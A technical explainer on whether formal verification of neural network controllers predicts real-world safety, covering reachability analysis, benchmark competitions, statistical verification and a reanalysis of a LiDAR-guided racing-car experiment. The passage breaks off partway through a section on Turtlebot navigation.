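# Does formal verification of a neural controller predict safe behaviour in the real world?

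## What does it mean to verify a neural controller?

A neural controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings, or estimates of a machine's state, into commands for that machine, such as a steering angle for a car or a thrust for a drone. Engineers train these networks instead of programming them, so they usually have no complete written statement of what the network should do for every input. Test runs cover only the situations that someone thought to try. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that the controlled machine will avoid unsafe states from every starting state in a given range, including those nobody tested.

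The proof, though, covers a mathematical model of the machine, its sensors and its surroundings, and a physical car or drone will differ from that model to some degree. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap. Experiments are therefore needed to show how well such proofs predict what physical machines do, and few have tested this directly. Interpreting those experiments requires a fairly exact idea of what a proof establishes.

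### The closed loop and the safety claim

Verification tools analyse a closed loop made up of the controller, the plant and the sensors. The plant is the physical system under control, or the equations that model it. At fixed intervals the sensors sample the plant's state, the network computes a command from the reading, and the actuators hold that command until the next one arrives. The plant keeps moving in the meantime, so each reading depends on the previous command. If a command is slightly wrong, later commands may correct the error, or it may grow.

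A safety claim about such a loop has several parts. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, set them out for a controller that steers a drone away from other aircraft. Their plant is a set of equations for the relative position, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and once a second the controller picks one of five turn rates. The starting states are all those in which the other aircraft first comes within the drone's sensor range of 8,000 feet, on any heading that takes it inside. The unsafe set contains every state with less than 500 feet between the two, and the time limit is 20 seconds. Write $I$ for the starting states, $E$ for the unsafe set, $\tau$ for the time limit and $\phi(t)$ for the state at time $t$. The claim is then

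$$\phi(t) \notin E \quad \text{for every } \phi(0) \in I \text{ and every } t \text{ with } 0 \le t \le \tau.$$

A controller counts as verified once a tool has proved a particular statement about it for a given model, set of starting states and time limit. If those starting states don't include an aircraft that the sensors first detect at 3,000 feet, the proof doesn't cover that case.

In the drone example, the controller receives the plant's state directly. Many controllers receive only raw sensor readings, so a claim about them also needs an observation model, which is a set of equations for what the sensors would read in each state of the plant. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) wrote one to prove that a small racing car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls of a hallway for 7 seconds. Their model computes the length of each laser-scanner beam from the positions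 of the car and the walls.

A proof's verification assumptions are everything it takes as given about the plant, the sensors, the surroundings and the computer. Some of these are false in small ways, and everyone involved knows it. For example, Clavière and colleagues assume that an aircraft responds instantly to a new command, and remark that this is unrealistic but common practice.

The result of a verification can depend on small modelling assumptions. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a yearly friendly competition in which developers run their verification tools on a shared set of benchmark problems. In one problem, a network must bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second. Three tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach) modelled a controller that issues a command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between, and all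 three proved that the pendulum arrives in time. The fourth, immrax, used the same network and pendulum equations but modelled the network as acting continuously, and it found a starting state from which the pendulum arrives late. Each verdict is correct for its own model, but at most one of those models can match a given physical pendulum.

### Reachability analysis

The standard way to prove a claim of this kind is to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the modelled system could be in at a given time.

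1. Begin with the whole set of starting states instead of a single one.
2. Bound the network's outputs over that set. In the simplest version the tool carries a lower and an upper limit through the network layer by layer: it works out the smallest and largest weighted sum that each neuron could receive, then applies the neuron's activation function to both.
3. Move the set through the plant equations for one control period, allowing every command within the bounds. The result has to cover the moments in between as well as the end of the period. Clavière and colleagues fault an earlier analysis of the same aircraft problem for checking separate instants only, which leaves room for a collision between two checks.
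4. Check whether the new set overlaps the unsafe set.
5. If it does not, take the new set as the starting point and repeat until the time limit.

If no overlap ever appears, the controller is verified.

In a toy example, a cart rolls toward a wall, and its state is its distance $x$ from the wall in metres. Once a second, a network takes $x$ as input and commands a speed $u$ of $x/2$ metres per second, which the cart adopts at once and holds for one second. The plant equation is therefore $x_{\text{next}} = x - u$. A real network would have many neurons, but one that computes $x/2$ keeps the arithmetic short. The cart starts between 8 and 10 metres away, every distance below 0.5 metres is unsafe, and the time limit is three seconds.

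In this model the cart is safe. Each step halves the distance, so a cart that starts at 8 metres is at 4, then 2, then 1, and no other start brings it closer. Now the same three steps with intervals:

| Step | Distance at start (m) | Commanded speed (m/s) | Computed distance at end (m) | True distance at end (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 10 | 4 to 5 | 3 to 6 | 4 to 5 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 1.5 to 3 | 0 to 4.5 | 2 to 2.5 |
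| 3 | 0 to 4.5 | 0 to 2.25 | −2.25 to 4.5 | 1 to 1.25 |

The 3 in the first row comes from 8 − 5. That subtraction pairs the nearest cart with a speed that only the farthest cart would have, so the computed range includes positions that no cart can reach. The extra width carries over into the next step, and after two seconds the computed range reaches the wall, so the proof fails. The computed range grows by half at each step, even though the true range halves.

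### Why "not verified" differs from "unsafe"

The computed set in the example is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every reachable state plus some unreachable ones. This makes the method sound, so whatever it proves is true of the model. It also makes the method incomplete, meaning that it can fail to prove a safe controller safe, because the overlap with the unsafe set may consist entirely of unreachable states. To show that a controller is unsafe in the model, a tool needs to find an actual run that reaches an unsafe state. The search for such runs is called falsification, and it cannot prove safety, because a thousand safe runs do not rule out an unsafe one. Tools therefore return one of three verdicts: verified, falsified or unknown. Many controllers described as "not verified" because no proof was found have nothing wrong with them.

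The quadrotor problem in the 2026 competition illustrates this. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has to bring a drone to a target height and keep it there. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that it does, and CROWN-Reach took just under an hour. JuliaReach returned "unknown", although its simulations looked correct. It managed a proof only after its developers cut the starting range of each of the six uncertain variables to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a millionth of a millionth of the original volume. All three tools analysed the same controller in the same model, so the "unknown" was due to JuliaReach's limited precision.

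The usual fix is to split the starting set. For the cart, this means cutting the 2-metre starting range into ten 20-centimetre pieces and analysing each one separately. For the piece nearest the wall, 8 to 8.2 metres, the computed distances after the three steps are 3.9 to 4.2, then 1.8 to 2.25, then 0.675 to 1.35 metres. These all stay above 0.5 metres, the nearest unsafe distance. The other nine pieces start and end farther away, and since every possible start lies in some piece, the ten proofs together cover the whole range. Splitting works because false pairings add less error when the piece is narrower. The computed set still comes within 0.175 metres of the nearest unsafe distance, while the true gap in the model is 0.5 metres.

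A tool can also avoid the false pairings by tracking how the command depends on the state. Substituting $u = x/2$ into the plant equation gives $x_{\text{next}} = x/2$ exactly, with no slack. CROWN-Reach does this approximately, by bounding the network's output between two linear functions of the input and combining these with a polynomial description of the plant's motion. Real networks are not linear, so some slack remains, and CROWN-Reach still had to split the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 pieces. Ivanov and colleagues similarly cut their car's 20-centimetre-wide starting strip into slices of 0.5 centimetres or less.

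### What size of controller the tools can handle

The number of analyses grows quickly as more variables are split. Ten pieces are enough for one uncertain variable, but ten pieces in each of six variables require a million separate analyses. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the previous year's round, in which five tools worked on the same 12 benchmarks. One of the five, NNV, needed 1,400 pieces for the pendulum, which has only two state variables.

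The benchmark controllers are small by the standards of modern machine learning. Sasaki and colleagues note that no controller in the 2026 benchmarks has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The largest numbers of inputs and outputs are 12 and 6, both in an airplane controller. Three tools found a run in which that controller breaks its specification, which takes far less work than a proof. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues gave identical limits for 2025. The verdicts hardly changed between the two years, though some proofs became faster. JuliaReach, for example, cut one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14. The organisers chose these problems, so their sizes are not a strict limit on what the tools can handle. Still, several of the problems remain partly or wholly unsolved, which suggests that the tools are working near their limit.

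Network size is only part of the difficulty. In a car-following benchmark, the lead car brakes suddenly and the network must keep a safe gap for 5 seconds. This takes 50 control steps, and all four tools proved it in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. Balancing a pole on a cart requires a command every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so slack accumulates over 500 steps. CORA proved this only after the starting range of each of the four variables was reduced to 40 percent. In a spacecraft-docking problem, the plant equations are simple and the simulated runs look stable, yet CORA's reachable set grows uncontrollably over time, and no tool has proved the full problem. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear form of the safety condition, a speed limit that depends on distance.

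### Network-only properties and statistical verification

Because closed-loop proofs are hard, many published results about neural networks and safety establish something else.

A network-only property is a statement about the network's outputs for a set of inputs, and its proof does not model the plant. For the cart, one such property is "at any distance between 0.5 and 1 metre, the commanded speed is at most 0.5 metres per second". A tool could prove this instantly. If the network issues a command every three seconds instead of every second, the property still holds because the network has not changed, but a cart that starts at 8 metres travels at 4 metres per second for three seconds and hits the wall. Tools for network-only properties can handle much larger networks than closed-loop tools can, and they have a separate competition, VNN-COMP.

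Statistical verification tests the closed loop of controller and system, but it does not guarantee safety in every scenario. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) apply it to controllers for a cart-pole and a quadrotor in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*. They repeatedly draw a random scenario, consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and run it in a simulator. If no run breaks a constraint, they can state with a chosen confidence that the probability of a violation is below a chosen bound.

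The number of runs needed follows from a short calculation. Let $e$ be the highest failure probability one is willing to accept and $d$ the accepted risk of being fooled. Suppose the controller is in fact worse than $e$. Then each independent trial passes with probability below $1 - e$, and all $n$ trials pass with probability below $(1-e)^n$. So it is enough to choose $n$ large enough that

$$(1-e)^n \le d, \quad \text{which means} \quad n \ge \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

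With $e = d = 1\%$ the right-hand side is about 458.2, so 459 failure-free trials are enough. The 99 percent confidence describes the test procedure, which a controller with a failure rate above 1 percent would pass at most one time in a hundred. It does not mean that a particular controller that passes has a 99 percent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how many of the controllers tested are bad.

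The calculation does not depend on the size of the network or the form of the plant equations, so the method scales well. But it needs more trials as the tolerated failure rate shrinks. Clavière and colleagues quote a typical aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 99 percent confidence would take about 4.6 billion simulated hours without a failure. Rare failures can also be concentrated in a corner of the starting set. In one double-pendulum benchmark, CROWN-Reach found a violation by starting all four variables at the top of their ranges. If the failing starts filled only the top tenth of each range, they would make up a ten-thousandth of the starting set, and 459 random trials would miss them about 95 percent of the time. The statistical claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent would still be true, since the actual rate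 would be 0.01 percent, but a reachability proof could not succeed.

The failure bound also holds only for scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the simulator's. If outdoor gusts are stronger than the sampled disturbances, the bound no longer applies.

### Agreement and discrimination

"Verification predicts safe behaviour" can mean two things, and an experiment may support one without the other. Agreement means that verified controllers turn out to be mostly safe in use. Discrimination means that verified controllers turn out to be safer in use than those not verified. Here are invented counts for 100 controllers:

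| | Safe in use | Unsafe in use | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 57 | 3 | 95% |
| Not verified | 38 | 2 | 95% |

Agreement is high, at 95 percent, but discrimination is zero because the controllers without a proof did equally well. The verdicts would therefore not help an engineer choose between two of these controllers. Because nearly all the controllers are safe, any label would show high agreement, even one assigned by coin toss. An easy test track is enough to produce such a table.

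Agreement can also be poor when discrimination is strong. If 30 of the 60 verified controllers were safe and only 4 of the other 40, agreement would be only 50 percent, but verified controllers would be safe 50 percent of the time and the others 10 percent. The verdict would help someone choose between controllers, but someone deciding whether to put a verified controller on a public road would decline because half of the verified controllers were unsafe.

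Verification might plausibly discriminate between controllers that are safe in the real world and those that are not, because a network whose commands swing sharply with small changes in its input is hard to bound and may also cope badly with a slightly inaccurate sensor. One of the 2026 benchmarks compares two controllers for the same robot navigation task, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to behave consistently over whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary one and 2.3 seconds for the other, and JuliaReach could not verify the ordinary one. But CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both controllers safe in the model, so the two differ in how hard they are to verify and not in modelled safety. The benchmark cannot show whether they would behave differently on a physical robot, which would take an experiment with both kinds of controller. A study that tests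 only verified controllers fills in only the first row of the table, so it can measure agreement but not discrimination.

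## What happened when verified controllers drove a real car?

Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran the first direct test. They trained twelve neural controllers to steer a model of a small racing car, tried to prove each one safe in that model, and then had all twelve drive the physical car through a hallway with the same dimensions as the one in the model. Two of the twelve had no proof, so the results allow a comparison between verified and unverified controllers, though the unverified group is very small.

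The car is an F1/10, a one-tenth-scale racer built for an autonomous driving competition. It can reach 40 miles per hour, but in these tests it ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second (about 5 miles per hour). The controller set only the steering angle, using only readings from the car's laser scanner, or LiDAR.

### The model of the car and its scanner

The plant model has four state variables: the position $(x, y)$, the speed $v$ and the heading $\theta$. With steering angle $\delta$ and throttle $u$, the equations are

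$$\dot x = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot v = c_a\big(c_m(u - c_h) - v\big), \qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{l}\tan\delta,$$

where $l$ is the distance between the front and rear axles, 0.45 metres. Ivanov and colleagues fitted the other constants to the car, with $c_m = 0.2$ and $c_h = 4$. At their throttle setting of 16, the car stops accelerating when $v = 0.2 \times (16 - 4) = 2.4$ metres per second.

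The steering angle cannot exceed 15 degrees, so the car's tightest turn has a radius of $0.45/\tan 15°$, or about 1.7 metres. The hallway is 1.5 metres wide. A car in the middle has to start turning about 0.9 metres before the inner corner, and it passes that corner with about 37 centimetres to spare. The property to be proved requires at least 30 centimetres of clearance. The controller issues ten commands a second, and at top speed the car travels 24 centimetres between commands, so a few bad commands near the corner could steer it into a wall.

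These equations assume that the car never slips sideways. The full model has a slip angle, but the formula for it contains an arctangent, which most verification tools do not support, so Ivanov and colleagues set the angle to zero. They saw no significant loss of accuracy at low speed.

In the observation model, the measured length of a ray that meets a wall at angle $\varphi$ is $d/\sin\varphi$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall at its nearest point. In the middle of the hallway $d$ is 0.75 metres, so a ray that meets the side wall head-on measures 0.75 metres, and turning the car by one degree barely changes that. A ray that meets the wall at 10 degrees measures 4.3 metres, and at 11 degrees it measures 3.9, so one degree of uncertainty about the heading becomes 40 centimetres of uncertainty in the network's input. The analysis is harder near a corner, because the tool may be unable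 to determine which of two walls a ray hits and then has to follow both possibilities as separate cases.

A full scan has 1,081 rays, far too many for this kind of analysis. The twelve controllers that drove the car used 21 of them, spaced 11.5 degrees apart, with a maximum range of 5 metres.

### Training and proving the twelve controllers

The controllers learned by reinforcement learning, in which a training program let them drive in the model and adjusted them to earn more reward. A controller gained 10 points for each step without a crash and lost 100 for a crash. Outside the turns, it also lost points for large steering angles, because smooth steering is easier to verify. Six controllers were trained with DDPG, an algorithm in which a second network, the critic, learns to estimate how much reward a command will eventually bring. The other six were trained with TD3, a later variant that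 uses two critics to make training more stable. In each group of six, three networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons and three had two layers of 128. Networks with identical settings still differed, because training involves chance.

The verification tool was Verisig. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, started from the fact that reachability tools for physical systems already know how to follow differential equations, and found a way to turn a neural network into one. Each neuron in these controllers takes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\tanh z$. Let $h(t) = \tanh(zt)$. Then $h(0) = 0$, $h(1) = \tanh z$, and in between

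$$\dot h = z\,(1 - h^2).$$

A tool can therefore compute the neuron's output by running this equation for one unit of artificial time while the car's own time is paused, and it repeats this layer by layer. The network and the car together become a single hybrid system, meaning one that switches between several sets of differential equations. An existing tool called Flow* computes this system's reachable set.

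Each proof had to cover the full 7 seconds from every starting position in the 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway. In 7 seconds, the car can reach top speed, take the first right turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. Verisig analysed the strip in pieces of 0.5 centimetres. If that failed, Ivanov and colleagues cut the pieces to 0.2 centimetres, and then to 0.1.

Seven controllers passed with 0.5-centimetre pieces and three more with 0.2-centimetre pieces. The team stopped the analysis of the last two, both trained with DDPG, when it hadn't finished after ten hours on the smallest pieces.

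The proofs took a lot of computing time. Verifying a 128-neuron TD3 controller took an average of 22,994 seconds for each of its 40 pieces, or more than ten days in total on one processor core, although an 80-core machine can work on many pieces at once. Across the study, analysing the network took only about a tenth of the time, and analysing the car and the scanner took most of the rest. Verification quickly became impractical as the number of scanner rays increased. It finished for 98 of the 100 pieces of a controller with 41 rays, but no run with 61 rays finished.

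### Why a reflected ray reads as open space

A laser scanner measures distance from the light that comes back. When a ray hits a shiny surface at an angle, it can bounce away down the hallway, and the measured distance is then much too long. On this car, the reading in these cases was typically the scanner's maximum range, as if there were no obstacle in that direction.

If the car is in the middle of the hallway and a ray pointing straight at the left wall hits a metal door frame, the network receives a reading of 5 metres instead of the correct 0.75. A wide opening in the wall would give the same reading. In simulation, the network learned to steer by such openings because that is how a turn appears in the scan, so a false opening may well make it steer the car toward the wall.

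The proofs do not cover scans with a gap where there is a wall, because the observation model produces one set of readings for each position and heading, and none of those sets has such a gap. Ivanov and colleagues knew about the problem. They parked the car at known positions, compared real scans with the model's predictions, and found that more than 90 percent of the non-reflected rays were within 5 centimetres of the predicted values.

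The researchers drove every controller in two versions of the hallway, one with most of the reflective surfaces covered and one left as it was. This let them vary how closely the real hallway matched the model.

### The physical runs

Each controller made ten runs of seven seconds in each version of the hallway.

| Controller | Size of starting pieces in the proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, unmodified |
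|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 2/10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 3 | no proof | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.2 cm | 10/10 | 8/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.2 cm | 7/10 | 4/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 3 | no proof | 9/10 | 0/10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 8/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
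| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 10/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 5/10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 3 | 0.5 cm | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| All twelve | | 109/120 | 72/120 |

A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall. The proved property is stricter and forbids the car from coming within 0.3 metres of a wall. Part of that margin has to cover the car's own body, since the model tracks only a single point, but a run in which the car passed a few centimetres from a wall would still have broken the property and counted as safe. The 109 safe runs are therefore an upper limit on how often the property held. The true number is hard to work out from the recordings, which contain laser scans but no independent measurement of the car's position.

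If the model had been exact, the verified controllers could not have crashed, but they crashed in 10 of their 100 runs in the covered hallway. Ivanov and colleagues attribute these crashes to reflections that the covering had not eliminated, and they show a scan from one of the crashes. In the unmodified hallway, the verified controllers crashed in 36 of 100 runs. The controllers, the car and the proofs were the same in both cases. Only the hallway's surfaces differed, and in the unmodified hallway one assumption in the observation model failed more often.

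The paper exists in two versions with different tables, and the counts here come from the final one. In a 2019 preprint, Ivanov and colleagues list seven controllers as proved, four as unfinished and one for which the tool crashed. They also give the second 128-neuron TD3 controller 9 safe runs out of 10 in the unmodified hallway, instead of the 5 in the final version. Verified controllers did better than the rest in that hallway in both versions, but the gap is smaller based on the preprint's tables (67 percent to 58) than on the final ones (64 percent to 40).

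### "Strongly correlated with safe performance"

Ivanov and colleagues conclude from the runs in the covered hallway that the verification result is "strongly correlated with safe performance". Sorting the runs by whether the controller had a proof leads to a different conclusion.

| | Safe | Crashed | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered hallway** | | | |
| Verified (10 controllers) | 90 | 10 | 90% |
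| Not verified (2 controllers) | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| **Unmodified hallway** | | | |
| Verified (10 controllers) | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Not verified (2 controllers) | 8 | 12 | 40% |

In the covered hallway, agreement between verdicts and outcomes was high, but the verdicts did not distinguish safe controllers from unsafe ones. Controllers without a proof did slightly better than those with one. The correlation between "verified" and "safe" was −0.06, where 1 would mean that every verified run and no other run was safe. The paper also reports that crashes were spread uniformly across the networks, which is further evidence that the verdicts did not predict which controllers would crash.

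Ivanov and colleagues probably meant that controllers proved safe in the model were mostly safe in a hallway that resembled it, and the data support that. But "correlated" suggests a comparison with controllers that failed verification, and the runs in the covered hallway provide no evidence of a correlation in that sense. They also don't show that proofs are useless for choosing a controller. The controllers that failed verification had only 20 runs, and the 19 safe ones would be just about compatible with a true safe rate of 75 percent. All twelve controllers also came from the same simulator and the same reward for not crashing, so the two without proofs may well be safe in the model too.

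The results from the unmodified hallway look more promising for verification, with safe rates of 64 percent against 40 percent. If all 120 runs were independent, that gap would be about two standard errors, the conventional borderline for taking a difference seriously. But they are far from independent, because ten runs by one controller in one hallway, with the same shiny surfaces in the same places, tend to turn out alike. If every run had an independent 60 percent chance of being safe, a controller would crash in all ten of its runs about once in ten thousand tries, yet two of the twelve controllers did so.

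It makes more sense to treat the twelve controllers as the units of analysis. The two without a proof had 8 and 0 safe runs. Their average of 4 is far from both scores, and a third unverified controller could have changed the average a lot. Of the 66 possible pairs of controllers, 13 have a total of 8 safe runs or fewer, so labels assigned at random would produce a result at least this favourable to verification about one time in five.

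### Did an easy proof mean a robust controller?

Besides a yes or no, the tool's output shows how small the pieces had to be, which was 0.5 centimetres for some proofs and 0.2 for others. Ivanov and colleagues interpret the need for smaller pieces as a sign that the network is more sensitive to its inputs. They show that the simulated paths of two such networks vary wildly with the starting position, and note that both networks behaved unsafely on the real car. If they are right, the piece size should predict which controllers coped with reflections.

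In the unmodified hallway, the seven controllers proved with 0.5-centimetre pieces were safe in 52 of 70 runs (74 percent), while the three that needed 0.2-centimetre pieces were safe in 12 of 30 (40 percent). In the covered hallway, the two groups were nearly level, at 64 of 70 (91 percent) and 26 of 30 (87 percent).

However, six of the seven easy proofs belong to TD3 controllers, and all three of the harder ones belong to DDPG controllers. Splitting the unmodified runs by training algorithm as well gives this:

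| | 0.5 cm pieces | 0.2 cm pieces | No proof | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2/10 (1 controller) | 12/30 (3 controllers) | 8/20 (2 controllers) | 22/60 |
| TD3 | 50/60 (6 controllers) | none | none | 50/60 |

TD3 controllers were safe in 83 percent of runs and DDPG controllers in 37 percent. This gap is hard to attribute to chance, because only 8 of the 924 ways to divide the twelve controllers' scores into two groups of six give a chosen group at least 50 safe runs, the TD3 total. Among the DDPG controllers, which were all trained the same way, those with easier proofs did not drive more safely. The one with the easiest proof crashed in eight of its ten runs. The two best were each safe in eight of ten runs, and one of them had no proof.

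The training algorithm may be a confounder, with TD3 happening to produce controllers that are easy to verify and that also cope with reflections, for largely unrelated reasons. Or TD3 may produce smoother networks, and the smoothness may make them both easier to verify and better at driving. In that case, the size of the pieces would measure something useful, and an engineer could use it to pick the better controllers without knowing which algorithm trained them. The DDPG results are only weak evidence against this second explanation, because there is one controller in the first cell and three in the second. Separating the two explanations would require several TD3 controllers that are hard to verify and several DDPG controllers that are easy to verify. This study has no hard-to-verify TD3 controllers and only one easy-to-verify DDPG controller.

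The algorithm used to train a controller predicts its score as well as the verification results do. All the TD3 controllers were verified with the same piece size, so the verification results don't explain why five of them scored 9 and one scored 5.

### Putting the reflections into the simulator

To test whether reflections caused the crashes, Ivanov and colleagues checked whether simulating them would reproduce the pattern for four of the controllers. They dropped five randomly chosen rays around the corner, which resembled a scan from one of the real crashes, and counted how many simulated runs stayed safe.

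| Controller | Simulated runs safe with five rays missing | Real runs safe, unmodified hallway |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 24% | 0/10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons, no. 2 | 51% | 4/10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons, no. 1 | 75% | 9/10 |
| TD3, 128 neurons, no. 1 | 83% | 9/10 |

The simulation separates the controllers that did badly in the hallway from those that did well, which the proofs did not do, since all four controllers have proofs in the ideal model. The percentages are also roughly right. Even the 0 out of 10 would happen about 6 percent of the time if the true rate were 24 percent. However, the team chose the fault pattern after seeing what went wrong. Each algorithm produced two of the four controllers, so any test that TD3 networks tend to pass would rank them about the same way. The team also tried to train a controller that could handle missing rays, but failed with these algorithms.

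In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Waite, Robey, Ivanov and colleagues replaced the random faults with a model learned from the real recordings. For 115 recorded runs, they estimated where the car had been at each moment and marked every ray that differed from the ideal model by more than a threshold. Then they trained a network to predict, from the car's position and heading, which rays would be reflected. The simulator sets those rays to maximum range. This is more realistic than dropping rays at random, because a metal surface stays in one place and reflects at particular angles.

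The researchers ran all twelve controllers in this simulator. With the version of the reflection model that they later used for verification, the first two 64-neuron DDPG controllers and the third 128-neuron one were safe in 16, 31 and 29 percent of simulated runs. On the real car, these three were safe in 0, 2 and 0 runs out of ten, although two of them had been proved safe in the ideal model. The other nine controllers were each safe in more than 60 percent of simulated runs and in 4 to 9 runs out of ten on the car.

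The simulator that included reflections identified the worst controllers, two of which had passed verification under a model without reflections. This evidence is somewhat weaker because Waite and colleagues had too little data to hold any back, so they trained the reflection model on the same runs they compared it with. The comparison is still a partial test of the model, because the simulated cars drift away from the recorded paths. Some of the simulator's predictions were also clearly wrong. The second 128-neuron DDPG controller was safe in 88 percent of simulated runs but in only 4 of 10 real ones, and the cruder simulation with five missing rays had come closer, at 51 percent. The real safe rates in Waite and colleagues' paper match the 2019 preprint where it differs from the 2020 version, and the paper describes all twelve controllers as verified, although the 2020 table lists two without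 a proof.

A separate simulation study suggests that a controller's performance with an accurate scanner is a poor guide to its performance with a faulty one. For *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022), Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues, again including Ivanov, trained six new controllers for the same hallway, three with each algorithm. They simulated 50,000 runs per controller with each of three scanner models. The first gave accurate readings with a little noise, the second had five random rays missing for the whole run, and the third had faults learned from the real recordings. For each run they measured the car's margin beyond a required distance from the walls, and they scored each controller by the margin it met or exceeded in 90 percent of its runs.

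All six controllers met the requirement by 4 to 9 centimetres with accurate readings, but fell short of it by 5 to 12 centimetres with learned faults. The controller with the largest margin under accurate readings came last under learned faults, and the one that came first under learned faults had ranked fifth with accurate readings. Cleaveland and colleagues found "little correlation" between performance with the accurate scanner and performance with either faulty one, while the two faulty scanners gave more similar rankings. This comparison covered only six controllers and involved no proof or moving car. But a proof for the ideal scanner also applies only to accurate readings, and the study shows that performance with those can be a poor guide to which controller will cope with faulty ones.

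Cleaveland and colleagues also checked how realistic the three scanner models were. They fed the controllers real scans from the straight part of the hallway and compared the resulting steering commands, which range from −15 to 15 degrees, with the commands in simulation. For the accurate scanner, the two distributions differed by 2.0 to 7.6 degrees, depending on the controller. Dropping rays at random left the difference about the same, at 2.0 to 7.9 degrees, while the learned faults reduced it to between 0.9 and 2.4 degrees. Dropping rays at random therefore seems useful as a stress test, but it doesn't reproduce conditions in the actual hallway well.

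### Proofs that include the faults

Waite and colleagues took one of the good controllers, the second 64-neuron TD3 network, and put a small network in front of it to clean up the scan. They then used Verisig to prove that, in a model that includes the learned reflections, the combination gets around the first corner without a crash when it starts from the same 20-centimetre strip.

This took 2.8 years of computing time, compared with under four days for the original proof of the same controller. Whenever the tool cannot determine whether a ray will be reflected, it has to follow both cases, and there were almost seven cases on average. The starting strip also had to be cut into 8,236 pieces, many of them a fortieth of a millimetre wide, and each piece took about three hours on average. The result covers only this hallway with these surfaces. A new metal cabinet by the corner would add reflections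 that the model does not include. Even without such changes, the learned model predicted the complete pattern of faults correctly in only 87 percent of scans.

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, avoid modelling individual rays. In their version of the racing car, a neural network estimates the car's state from the scan, and a conventional controller, not a neural one, steers by that estimate. They measure the estimation errors on recorded runs and derive a limit that the errors on a new run should stay within. In the simplest case, with one error from each of 99 runs and a target of 95 percent, the limit is the 95th smallest error, because the error from a new run from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Errors tend to be larger in some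 positions and orientations, such as where rays are reflected, so they set separate limits for separate regions of the state space. A reachability tool then computes where the car could go if every estimate can be wrong by up to the limit. The resulting safety claim holds with a stated probability, provided future runs resemble the recorded ones.

Waite and colleagues left testing on the physical car to future work. Others have reused the hallway as a benchmark. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), for example, simulates it with three or five rays missing or with heavy noise on the readings. But nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 240 physical runs that Ivanov and colleagues recorded, either with the same controllers or with a larger set that includes more than two controllers without a proof.

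## Do verification results pick out the safer controller on other robots?

The racing-car experiment included only two controllers without a proof, too few to show whether verification results distinguish safe controllers from unsafe ones. Other groups have run controllers with various kinds of verification results on small wheeled robots, a motorised cart that balances a pole, and a quadrotor. None of these studies was designed to test this, but several provide relevant evidence. Some controllers with good verification results did badly on the physical machine, and others with nearly identical results behaved very differently from each other.

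### Rejecting 778 controllers out of 780

The largest pool of controllers comes from work on the Turtlebot 3, a research robot less than 20 centimetres in every direction. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, trained networks to drive it to a target without a map. Each network receives seven laser distances, spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the direction and distance of the target, and outputs one of three moves: 5 centimetres forward, a 30-degree left turn or a 30-degree right turn. The team used three reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 260 networks from each. All had a success rate of at least 96 percent during training, so that measure gave little reason to prefer one to another.

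They then checked six properties of each network with Marabou, a tool that determines whether any input in a given range produces a given kind of output. Three of the properties concern collisions. The simplest requires that the network not output the forward action when an obstacle is less than 18.5 centimetres straight ahead and every other beam reads at least 20 centimetres, which leaves the robot room to turn. The other two place the obstacle 30 degrees to the left or right. All three are network-only properties, since each concerns a single decision.

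The remaining three properties rule out turning on the spot forever, whether alternating right and left or always in one direction. They involve 2 or 12 decisions in a row, so the query must link each set of laser readings to the next. Amir and colleagues made this easy by setting the robot's turning angle equal to the angle between its beams. After a right turn, each beam points where its right-hand neighbour pointed before, so six of the seven new readings are copies of old ones.

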